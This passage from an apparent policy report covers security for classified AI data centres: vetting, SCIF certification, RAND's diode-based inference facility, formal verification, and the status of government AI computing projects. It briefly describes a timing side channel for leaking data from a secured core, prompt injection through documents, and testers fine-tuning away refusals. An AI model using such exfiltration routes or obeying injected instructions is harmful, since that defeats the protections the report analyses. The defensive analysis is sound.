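The U.S. government has shown some willingness to help. NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. It lists help with vetting among the support they can offer, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility.

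Closer government involvement could cause developers to lose some of their best people. Thiergart says some of the industry's foreign staff may be irreplaceable, and wants new forms of vetting that they can pass. Administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at US developers. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that industry objections kept the idea out of the president's June executive order. The SL5 draft does not settle how to vet foreigners to an equivalent standard.

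Vetting may miss a spy, so the two-person rules and the exit limit are meant to restrict what one spy can do. They are less effective against two spies who work the same shift, so NIST's catalog suggests rotating the pairs.

### Who certifies the building

A company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that its Red Zones meet the SCIF specifications. The task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It may not, because the company would be assessing its own work and would have to pay for any repairs. An outside assessor could reduce this conflict of interest but would still lack the government's classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services get into buildings.

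An intelligence agency could not rely on the company's certificate for secret material, so it would still have to accredit the rooms and authorize the computers itself. Much of the expensive construction would already be in place, so converting an SL5 site should be easier than converting an ordinary data center. The agency's main problem might be the site's staff, since the company's vetting would not give them security clearances.

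## RAND's design for a facility that only runs finished models

The SL5 draft is demanding largely because developers want to train and experiment inside the network. RAND's August 2026 proposal, the secure inference data center, would only store and run finished models, and nobody could create or change a model there. RAND intends the design to protect the developer's algorithms as well as the weights and the users' data.

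The design divides the facility into separate realms, so that an attacker who takes over one gains little control over the others. Data diodes carry information between realms in one direction only, and the realms exchange messages under rules that engineers have mathematically proved correct. In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" approach, engineers decide what the facility is for and then design everything, down to the circuits, to serve that purpose with as few features as possible.

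### How a data diode works

A typical data diode is a fiber-optic link with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so even an attacker who controls all its software cannot send a signal back over the link. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it usually does so in software, and an attacker who finds a flaw there may be able to change the rules.

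The drawback of a diode is that the sender never learns whether the data arrived. Computers on the internet normally confirm what they receive and request any missing pieces again. A diode blocks those replies, so the sender has to add redundant data that the receiver can use to rebuild lost pieces. If too much is missing, someone on the receiving side has to request a new copy by other means.

A diode that points into a facility keeps secrets in but lets malicious files enter. Power plants use outward-pointing diodes, which block incoming commands but let secrets leave, to send out sensor readings without exposing their controls. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an AI terminal that runs the model on the device, receives new data by broadcast or through a diode, and has no outward network path. A provisional patent application covers parts of this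 design, so its inventors have a commercial interest in it.

A data center whose users work in other buildings has to send answers out as well as take questions in, so it needs data diodes in both directions. Because an attacker could in principle send a command in with a question and get data out with an answer, the diodes cannot isolate the model by themselves. They force all traffic through a few known points, and the facility's security depends on the checks there.

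### From delivery to answer

Engineers could combine RAND's elements in several ways. The arrangement below illustrates one, for a model of one trillion weights at one byte each that serves 2,000 analysts. It has an intake room, a core that contains the accelerators, and separate gateways for questions and answers.

The developer encrypts and signs the weights file and records its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A courier brings the file to the intake room on a drive. Staff check the signature and send the file through an inward diode. The transfer takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. The core recalculates the hash and rejects the file if it does not match. If it matches, the core loads the weights into memory that other programs can read but not change.

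The core also needs the key to decrypt the weights. In a commercial design from NVIDIA that uses confidential computing, the model's owner releases the key only after checking the hardware at the customer's site. This exchange requires messages in both directions, so a facility with diodes would have to route it through its gateways or have a second courier bring the key.

When an analyst submits a question, the question gateway reduces it to plain text, pads it to a standard length and gives it a number. The question then goes through a second inward diode to the core. The model's answer leaves through an outward diode. The answer gateway checks that the answer is plain text of an allowed length and that its number matches a waiting question, then delivers it to the analyst who asked. The core cannot open a connection or choose a recipient.

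If each analyst gets 50 answers a day, each 4,000 bytes long, about 400 megabytes leave the core daily. A thief who replaced every answer with a piece of the model would need about 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to copy it, and the analysts would notice the missing answers much sooner.

### What a formal proof covers

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call formal methods a "qualitative leap in assurance" over standard ways of building software. With formal methods, engineers define mathematically what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program does it in every possible case, while testing can cover only some cases.

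One useful property to prove is noninterference, which here means that one analyst's questions have no effect on what another analyst sees. Let O(a, b) be everything analyst A observes when A asks question a and B asks question b. The property holds if

O(a, b) = O(a, b′)

for every possible a, b and b′. If engineers prove this, A cannot learn anything about B's questions from the system, whatever A types.

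Engineers cannot prove the same property for the weights, because a model's answers have to depend on them. At best, they can prove a limit on how much data leaves the core, such as 4,000 bytes for each question.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: the property, the mathematical model, the assumptions, the simplifications, and the match between the mathematical model and the deployed system. If the engineers who proved the 4,000-byte limit left timing out of their mathematical model, an attacker inside the core could leak four extra bits per answer by delaying each one by one of 16 amounts. Small leaks like this matter much more for secrets than for weights, because a 256-bit encryption key would get out in 64 answers, while copying the trillion-weight model would take two trillion. Engineers who noticed the gap could close it by releasing answers on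 a fixed schedule.

A proof about the gateways also doesn't show that the model's answers are true, or that the model will ignore a malicious instruction in a document. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a sound intelligence summary, so nobody can prove that a model will produce one.

### Which parts engineers can verify

Small programs with a fixed job are the best candidates for formal verification. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines that isolates programs from one another. Its first proof took about 20 person-years. In a DARPA program in the 2010s, professional hackers given access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system could not reach the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* describes such tools as available today, although DARPA funded many of them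 and is promoting their use.

AI has greatly reduced the cost since then. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs that 123 open-source libraries have certain security properties, in a project by Anthropic and a firm called Theorem. The results are narrow. According to Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, one covers only single-threaded test programs on a particular type of chip, with inputs up to a set size.

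*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is closer to RAND's concept-to-circuit idea. Its author, a formal methods specialist, used consumer AI subscriptions to build and verify a whole stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip layout ready for manufacture. Earlier stacks took expert teams years. The author does not claim that others could repeat this, and some layers are verified more thoroughly than others.

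It does not matter much whether an AI or a person wrote a proof, because a separate program checks each step. People still have to decide whether the proved property is the one they need.

The software that runs the model is harder to verify than the gateways because it divides the work among accelerators, handles many users at once and reuses memory for speed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that recently began building such software with machine-checked guarantees. The project includes researchers from Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL and is funded by the British research agency ARIA. One risk it addresses is that users who share a chip might see each other's queries. If researchers were only starting on this in 2026, an agency cannot yet count on a fully verified version.

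| Part of the facility | State of verification in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gateways and rules for exchanging messages | Feasible now if the formats stay simple |
| Kernel that separates programs | Done for seL4 on certain processors |
| Software that runs the model for many users | Research under way |
| Commercial accelerators | Needs the maker's cooperation, because the designs are secret |
| The model's own behavior | No precise definition to prove it against |

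The facility would therefore have a verified boundary around a core that engineers have mostly only tested. This is still valuable because the gateways would limit what could leave even if an attacker took over the software in the core.

### Starting from losses instead of controls

In a March 2026 talk, whose slides MIT hosts, Comer and Young described how such a design can come about. Their choices closely resemble RAND's August design, and Comer works at RAND, so the talk probably describes an earlier stage of the same work.

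Comer and Young adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method MIT engineers developed to prevent accidents. The team first agrees on which losses it cannot accept, such as a foreign state obtaining the weights. It then lists each step of a generic data center's work and removes every step and feature the mission can do without. For what remains, the team defines how each controller, whether a person or a machine, must behave. It repeats the process in more detail until it has a design. Comer and Young would first ask whether the facility needs remote administration, whereas someone starting from a catalog of controls would ask how to protect it.

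The slides list five decisions. The consequences in the last column are inferences.

| Topic | Decision | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, tolerates delay | Staff can stop the system to investigate a problem |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Nobody can administer or update it remotely |
| Design approach | Custom, for a single purpose | Fewer features to attack, but little reuse of existing halls |
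| Flow of materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in tampered parts, but slower repairs |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Fewer possible insiders, but broken machines wait longer |

The August design seems a little looser, with limited connectivity instead of none.

The method identifies what could go wrong if any of the remaining controllers acts, fails to act, or acts at the wrong time. For example, the answer gateway exposes a secret if it sends an answer to the wrong analyst, and troops may be harmed if it holds back a warning. Designers who consider only theft can easily miss the second danger.

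Comer and Young tell executives that the method can produce agreement on strategy in two days instead of two months, but give no data. They also caution that the details are accurate only if subject experts take part, and that a team needs a facilitator if it departs far from the standard process.

### Why leaving out training helps

Training would be hard to do in a facility with those five features, because researchers revise their code constantly and need to inspect the model while it learns. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) accommodates them by having code tested and signed before it enters a Weight Enclave, but the code still changes. An inference program repeats the same calculations for every piece of text, so engineers can verify parts of it once and then freeze it.

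A facility that only runs models also needs fewer functions, because it has no use for training data, stored checkpoints, or tools that change weights. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to alter the weights, the core can check at any time that their fingerprint hasn't changed. In training, the weights change at every step, so there is no correct fingerprint to compare them with.

Inference can also continue when some machines break, which makes it practical to keep technicians out. Suppose the core has 720 accelerators in servers of eight, and each server runs its own compressed copy of a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1. At the rate Meta recorded in training, the core would have about ten interruptions a month. If each one disabled a different server until the next monthly visit, 80 accelerators, or 11 percent, would be idle by then. The facility would still work, but more slowly.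 In a large training run, a single failure can stop thousands of chips until someone removes the faulty machine.

Little data has to leave a facility that only runs finished models, because users need only the models' answers. Researchers who train a model also need measurements from inside it, which can be far larger than any answer.

### Who would accept the constraints

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. An AI agent in such a facility could not search the web or operate other computers freely. Users would have to wait for new features, and technicians would have to wait for permission to enter. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments.

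Emergency response is an odd use for Comer and Young's version, which tolerates delays and interruptions, because someone directing a rescue may need an answer within seconds. A second facility could run the model when the first is unavailable, but it would have to hold another copy.

Intelligence agencies are more obvious customers, and they already work on isolated networks. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue that defense organizations should use air-gapped AI. Both work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center. They object to commercial cloud models mainly because the provider can see every question, and they cite Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. They also warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a model's input, and of hidden biases that could influence reports or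 executive decisions.

An air gap deals well with the first problem, because no outside company receives the questions. It is less effective against the other two. A document with hidden instructions can still mislead an isolated model, although the model cannot send secrets to an outside server. Moving a biased model across the gap on a drive does not remove its bias. The two researchers also cite European privacy law, which has little bearing on a US intelligence agency.

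Their case is about protecting the user's information and independence. An agency could get most of that protection by running a freely downloadable model on a server in a SCIF. RAND's more expensive design makes sense when the model is also worth stealing, or when the agency expects a leading state to make an exceptional effort to reach its data.

### Whether anyone could build it today

RAND says operators can build the facility today, but it also calls for prototypes. The two are compatible if "proven technologies" refers to the individual parts. Companies have sold data diodes for decades, and engineers have verified small kernels and protocols. The military also has cross-domain systems, which transfer data between networks of different classification, although many have not been formally verified.

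A prototype is necessary because parts that are each correct can fail when combined. For example, engineers might prove that the answer gateway always delivers an answer to whoever asked the question with the same number. The proof holds only if no two questions share a number. If the question gateway starts counting from one again after a power failure, an old answer still in the core could go to the wrong analyst, even though each gateway did what its own proof covers.

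*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no general-purpose software and accept only a few commands. The module would suit the core of RAND's facility very well, but it does not exist yet. An operator who started now would have to use commercial accelerators and rely on the building, the gateways and the staff to make up for the accelerators' weaknesses.

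RAND's claim is best understood as a judgment that such a facility can be built without a scientific breakthrough. Nobody can order one yet, or confirm that the design reaches SL5 until skilled attackers have tried to break into a working facility. RAND started the study on its own initiative and funded it from gifts and its own income, so the study does not commit any agency to build one. No prototype had become public by early December 2026.

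### A new model every few months

An intelligence agency could update a model without changing the facility's fixed software, because weights are data. If a developer released a new version every three months, the agency could replace the old weights file with each new one, as long as both had the same structure.

| What changes in the new version | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Only the values of the weights | Deliver the file, check it and test the model |
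| The model is also larger | Possibly add accelerators, which means letting technicians and equipment in |
| The model also uses new kinds of calculation | Write new software, repeat some of the proofs, and possibly replace chips |

In the first case, testing takes much longer than delivery. If testing takes six weeks, each version is six weeks old when it enters service and 19 weeks old when the next one replaces it. Most agencies could accept that. In the last case, if a team needs six months to rewrite and verify the software, it can handle only every second version. Each would be six months old when it enters service and a year old when it is replaced. AI could speed up the proofs, but people would still have to review the changes and test the whole system.

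Developers often change a model's structure between major versions, so the agency's contract should address these changes. The agency could pay the developer to keep producing versions that fit the facility, though these may be less capable than the newest model. It could also build two cores and prepare the next version in one while analysts use the other. This would let staff switch back if the new version performed badly, but it would roughly double the number of accelerators.

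Analysts may often need new information more than a new model. The agency can send in fresh reports every day through an inward diode, and the model can look them up without any change to its weights. The reports could contain malicious instructions, so they would need screening too.

Each new version also gives an attacker another opportunity, so four deliveries a year for ten years would give 40. The fingerprint shows that the file is the one the developer sent, but not that the developer's systems were secure when it made the file. According to security reviews described in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3. A foreign state could plant a flaw in the model at the developer before delivery, or steal the developer's copy, which RAND's facility does not protect.

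Freezing the software also goes against some current advice. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. An agency could partly follow that advice by studying its logs and updating the filters that screen reports before they reach the inward diode, while keeping the core frozen between deliveries. An agency that expected to patch the core every few weeks would need a different design.

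## What classified AI computing has been built or contracted

RAND's inference facility is still a design, but agencies and contractors already run AI in existing classified clouds. Companies and the Pentagon have announced plans for far more capacity. Most of the large projects announced since the Action Plan have no finished building, and none of their sponsors claims to meet SL5. The table shows the status of the main projects in early December 2026.

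| Project | Owner and customers | Classification and security basis | Announced size | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret and Top Secret regions | Amazon, for federal agencies | Accredited for Secret and Top Secret | Not public | General cloud computing, including AI | Operating, the first since 2014 |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | Amazon, for defense contractors | Secret, on infrastructure the military already uses | Not public | Contractors' own classified work | Launched in June 2026 |
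| Nuclear security agency's cloud | Built with Amazon for the agency | Secret/Restricted Data, with agency-wide authorization | Not public | Scientific AI | Authorized by mid-2026 |
| Amazon's government AI expansion | Amazon, for federal agencies | Unclassified to Top Secret, no new standard named | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | AI and supercomputing | Construction due to start in 2026 |
| CoreWeave and Leidos AI cloud | The two companies, for defense and intelligence agencies | SCIF accreditation | None given | Training and running models | Planned, no contract announced |
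| AI Arsenal | Defense Department, possibly also serving other agencies | SCIF accreditation, "hardened" buildings | Over 100 megawatts for each of the largest sites | Training and running models | Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion |
| Army base leases | Private developers on Army land | None named | None given | Commercial data centers and power plants | Army is seeking proposals |

### The clouds in operation

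AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, according to Amazon. It has since added a second region of each kind in the western United States, which lets agencies keep a distant backup. The company calls the 2014 region the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Analysts in other buildings can still reach it over the government's classified networks, and it offers many general-purpose services, so it is much less isolated than a Weight Enclave or RAND's design.

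Microsoft, Google and Oracle also have clouds that the government has approved for Secret and Top Secret data. Like Amazon, they do not say how many accelerators their clouds contain.

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry gives each defense contractor an isolated section of the military's AWS infrastructure and a private connection to it from the contractor's secure building (Konkel, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, June 30, 2026). Contractors previously could not put their own classified work on that infrastructure. They had to build and maintain separate systems on their premises, and those systems seldom supported generative AI. Northrop Grumman is the first to deploy the new service. Amazon suggests that engineers could use it to run AI on classified data or train models on sensitive operational information, and is offering the industry up to $20 million in credits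 over three years.

Intelligence agencies can get up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 if they move existing work to AWS. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said his agency would use the program and that its analysts already use language models to translate material and find information they might otherwise miss. The credits lower an agency's bill but do not pay for any particular new facility, so they are weak evidence of how much classified AI capacity exists.

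The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, announced its own cloud at the same time. It is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that includes nuclear weapon designs. It will host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to science.

### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

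Amazon announced the largest of these projects in November 2025. It plans to invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. Customers would be able to train, customize and run models on Amazon's or Nvidia's chips.

These figures cover Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions together with GovCloud, which is for sensitive but unclassified work, and Amazon has not published the split. At the same power per accelerator as the 12-megawatt hall described earlier, 1.3 gigawatts would supply about 780,000 accelerators. If Amazon put a tenth of them in its Top Secret regions, those regions would gain about 78,000, almost five times as many as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1.

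Amazon said it would break ground in 2026. In its update at the end of June, it mentioned the expansion but did not report that construction had begun. Amazon says the investment supports the Action Plan's priorities, but it does not promise protection against the most capable attackers the plan describes or mention a new security standard.

### Planned facilities

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents accelerators to leading AI developers, announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos on July 30, 2026. CoreWeave plans to offer its AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers, for training as well as inference (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would design the secure architecture, support accreditation and run cyber operations. The companies also want to connect the central cloud to equipment in the field, including some that works without a network connection.

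The announcement uses tentative words such as "intend" and "envisioned." It gives no site, capacity, opening date or government contract, and it makes the amount of computing depend on agencies' needs and federal funding. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) identifies clearance rather than chip supply as the main constraint. The article adds that CoreWeave has a commercial motive, because it depends on a handful of very large customers and wants others.

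The companies intend to use the same technology as the most advanced commercial AI sites. That should give agencies current equipment quickly, but the equipment would have the same weaknesses, such as vulnerable management controllers and internal traffic that is hard to inspect. SCIF accreditation covers the room and would not fix these weaknesses.

The Pentagon has a far larger plan of its own, the AI Arsenal initiative, for which it requested $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027. The initiative would replace scattered clusters of accelerators with government-owned data centers. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the department would build "hardened," SCIF-accredited facilities at several sites and fill them with an initial fleet of accelerators. A Pentagon official said the facilities would support AI across the federal government.

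The department's AI chief at the time, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, described three sizes of facility to Congress in May:

- National centers would have at least 100 megawatts each and stand next to new power plants on military bases.
- Regional centers of at least 10 megawatts would serve military commands and intelligence agencies.
- Mobile units of up to one megawatt would travel by truck, rail or ship and could work without any outside connection.

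A 100-megawatt center would hold about eight halls like the one in the earlier example, or 60,000 accelerators. Amazon's figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the Pentagon's request would buy roughly 770 megawatts. The actual capacity would probably be lower, because hardened buildings cost more than ordinary ones.

It is unclear how far the department has got. Stanley spoke of breaking ground on "640 million acres" of the department's land but did not name a site. That figure is roughly the area of all federal land, and the military has only a small part of it. Congress must also approve the money. DefenseScoop reports that the request includes mandatory funds, which the Pentagon expects to get through budget reconciliation, a process separate from annual appropriations. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War seeks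 $350 billion of such funds in total, so the Arsenal is competing with missiles, ships and aircraft for a place in the same bill.

Stanley said new infrastructure usually takes three to five years to build, and the department wants to use industry's existing capacity in the meantime. If the money arrived in 2027 and construction took that long, the first national center would open between 2030 and 2032.

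In November 2026 the Army offered to lease land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, for "commercial" data centers with their own power plants. This is not a classified computing program. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Army will not consider proposals for a data center alone. The leases are part of a wider effort to bring private capital into Army infrastructure. An earlier call for ideas drew 200 proposals, and the Army was moving ahead with data centers and factory upgrades, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026).

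A tenant could serve ordinary commercial customers from such a site. The offer does not appear to require a classified hall, though the Army might later want one there. A guarded base would help with accreditation, but commercial tenants would bring in uncleared workers and outside suppliers, which could offset some of that advantage.

### What the Defense Department has committed to

In its January 9 strategy, the Department of War (2026) addresses the Action Plan's central request in one sentence, saying it "will work with interagency partners to establish technical standards for new secure datacenters." This confirms that the Pentagon accepted part of the job, but the department sets no deadline, names no responsible official and does not describe the attacker the standards are meant to stop.

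Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest AI models to reach the military within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also promises frontier models to the department's three million staff "at all classification levels."

The 30-day target is hard to meet with the most secure designs. In the earlier example of a sealed facility, testing alone took six weeks, and a model with a new structure could need six months of software work. An ordinary classified cloud can update faster because its operators can change the software and add hardware as needed. The department's purchasing criterion therefore favors facilities that are harder to defend against a leading state.

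Hegseth also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and he told officials to speed up authorizations to operate. Most security rules for classified computing are directives and instructions, not laws. The board could presumably relax the department's own rules, but not those of the Director of National Intelligence, which include the SCIF specifications. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

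In a January speech, Hegseth said the department would develop computing power on its own bases and draw on private capital, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. MeriTalk reports that the computing roadmap NSPM-11 requires should also cover a test range where agencies can try out AI for national security uses. The test range and the high-security facilities both depend on funding from Congress.

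### Which models run on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement named seven companies and that the department added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, the developer of Grok. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle are better known for their clouds than for frontier models, so the eight agreements do not cover eight competing models.

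The companies will work on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as for highly restricted data. This probably includes Top Secret material. Level 7 is not part of the department's four-level scale for commercial clouds. The announcement does not mention new buildings, so the models can presumably run in data centers already approved.

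An agreement does not prove that a model is in use. The best public evidence of use comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's research. He told reporters on September 10 that users of Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and targeting, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Maven had more than 50,000 users in May, according to Stanley, so the military was running AI on a large scale months before there was a standard for high-security AI data centers.

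| Model | Classified networks | GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | In use on Maven by September 2026 | Since August 31, 2026 |
| xAI's Grok | In use on Maven by September 2026 | Since August 31, 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | Covered by the May 2026 agreement | Available before the other two |
| Anthropic's Claude | Pentagon removing it, about 90 percent done by September 10 | Not among the models announced |
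| Reflection's models | Covered by the May 2026 agreement | Not among the models announced |

The military used to rely on Claude alone for this work, Michael said. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Defense Department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." After talks failed, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two went to court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had switched from Claude months earlier and that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September. The change may not apply to the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department. Amazon's 2025 announcement listed Claude among the models it would offer to agencies.

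The dispute has affected the terms for other suppliers. Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. The White House says NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. An agency can easily enforce this if it holds its own copy of a model on an isolated network, because the developer has no connection to that copy. The developer then faces the trust dilemma described in NIST's draft.

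ChatGPT's August approval on GenAI.mil was for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), though news reports about the platform can give the impression that a model has reached classified systems. The platform's usage figures also deserve caution. The May 1 announcement credited users with "hundreds of thousands" of AI agents, but two weeks later Stanley told Congress the number was over 60,000. In September an official told Vincent that users could not build agents on the platform.

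### Whether any project claims to meet the plan's standard

No project in the table claims to meet SL5, and none could claim to meet the plan's own standard because it is unfinished. CoreWeave and the AI Arsenal rely on SCIF accreditation, and Amazon relies on its existing accredited regions. The May agreements use the department's impact levels. None of these approvals measures how well a facility protects model weights.

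The budget request calls the Arsenal buildings "hardened," which may mean more than meeting SCIF rules. Those rules do not require a building to survive an explosion, but Stanley cited Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf as a reason for the program, so the word could mean protection against drones and missiles. It could also refer to cyber defenses, since engineers use the same word for both. The department has not published a definition.

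Some of these facilities, including Amazon's, will probably be under construction years before NIST finishes its controls. If the agencies want them to reach the higher standard, they should reserve space now for shielding and a second set of encryption equipment, and put upgrade terms in the contracts. No such terms appear in the public announcements.

### What secrecy hides

The public does not know where most classified AI halls are, how many accelerators they contain or which versions of the models they run. It also cannot check how well the halls would resist an attack. An operator who had gone well beyond the SCIF rules would have good reason not to disclose it, so the absence of an SL5 claim does not prove that every site falls short of SL5. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex that orders further AI projects, some of which may involve computing facilities.

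The department has withheld other information. Two months after the May agreements, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use. She asked for the full terms, the safeguards and how the department tests and compares models. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. These questions are mostly about how the military uses AI, but the contracts would also show who is responsible for protecting the weights and who pays if a company's model leaks from a government network.

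The Pentagon's AI office may become a less useful source of information. It took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged it to publish as much as it had under its old name.

The largest sites will be hard to conceal entirely. A 100-megawatt center needs a power plant or a major grid connection, along with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Outsiders may be able to estimate its electricity use, and from that the maximum number of accelerators it could hold, but they could not tell whether those accelerators are training a model or answering analysts' questions.

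## Would these facilities train frontier models or only run them?

Public evidence suggests that government facilities will run frontier models and fine-tune some of them on secret data, while companies continue to pretrain the models in their own buildings. This would leave at least one copy of every model outside the government's defenses, which is the main reason to secure the training sites too.

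### Four activities

"Training" can mean a job that takes one rack of equipment a few hours or one that fills a campus for weeks. An agency could also put each kind of work in a different building, so it helps to consider four kinds separately.

Pretraining a frontier model needs by far the largest cluster. The training text is mostly public or licensed, so a company does not need a classified building for pretraining.

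**Post-training on classified data** needs an accredited building but may need very little computing. Engineers estimate that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 on a million reports of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, calculations. One rack of 72 accelerators, like those in the earlier Top Secret hall example, could finish in about nine hours if each accelerator performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, roughly 40 percent of its peak. Reinforcement learning on classified tasks could take far longer, because the model has to attempt each task many times.

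**Testing** needs a classified building only if the questions or the results are secret. Both would probably be secret in a test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, since experts would have to compare its answers with real designs. A list of a targeting system's mistakes would also need to be secret, because an enemy could use it. Testers sometimes fine-tune a copy of a model to stop it refusing requests, so they can learn what a thief could do with it. They could not do this in RAND's sealed facility, where nobody can change the weights.

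**Inference** needs a classified building whenever users' questions or documents are secret, even if anyone can download the model.

### What the documents cover

The main documents of 2025 and 2026 differ on which of these activities a high-security facility would host.

| Document | Pretraining | Post-training | Testing | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan passage, July 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
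| SL5 draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes, for internal use |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Agencies may customize models | Yes, at a test range | Yes |
| NIST draft, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| RAND design, August 2026 | No | No | Finished models only | Yes |

The Action Plan's word "deployed" suggests inference but does not rule out training in the same building, and the recommendation on classified computing refers more broadly to "AI workloads." However, the plan, in AGORA's copy, never proposes that the government pretrain a frontier model, and other parts of it imply that the models will come from industry. It recommends that agencies have the flexibility to "customize models to their own ends" and that the Defense Department arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also supports open models, partly because governments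 have sensitive data they cannot send to a closed model's vendor.

*Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), the White House's June 2026 memorandum, directs agencies to prefer adapting commercial or open-source AI. They may use customized models or develop their own if a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. That would allow an agency to train a model from scratch, but only as an exception. The high-security facilities are meant to support AI systems "operating at scale," which again suggests running models rather than training them.

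Guo and Tomlinson assume that the plan's facilities will train models as well as run them. The plan's passage does not mention training, so they are probably relying on what AI data centers do in general. NIST also writes for commercial operators, many of whom train models, so its draft is weak evidence of what the military and intelligence agencies intend.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is even weaker evidence on that point because it is meant for companies. Its "primary use case" is an AI lab close to fully automating its own research. Such a lab would have to train models inside the protected network, whereas RAND excludes training by design.

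### The plan to train on classified data

The most direct evidence of the Pentagon's intentions is a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defense official. It said the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had used such data only to answer questions. Training would build material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

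According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in an accredited data center, where staff would bring together a copy of a company's model and the classified data. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

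This is a plan for post-training, since it starts from a finished model. The use of secret data had not begun when the report appeared. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* repeats the account with the caveat "if true." Both articles depend on the same report, so they do not confirm each other.

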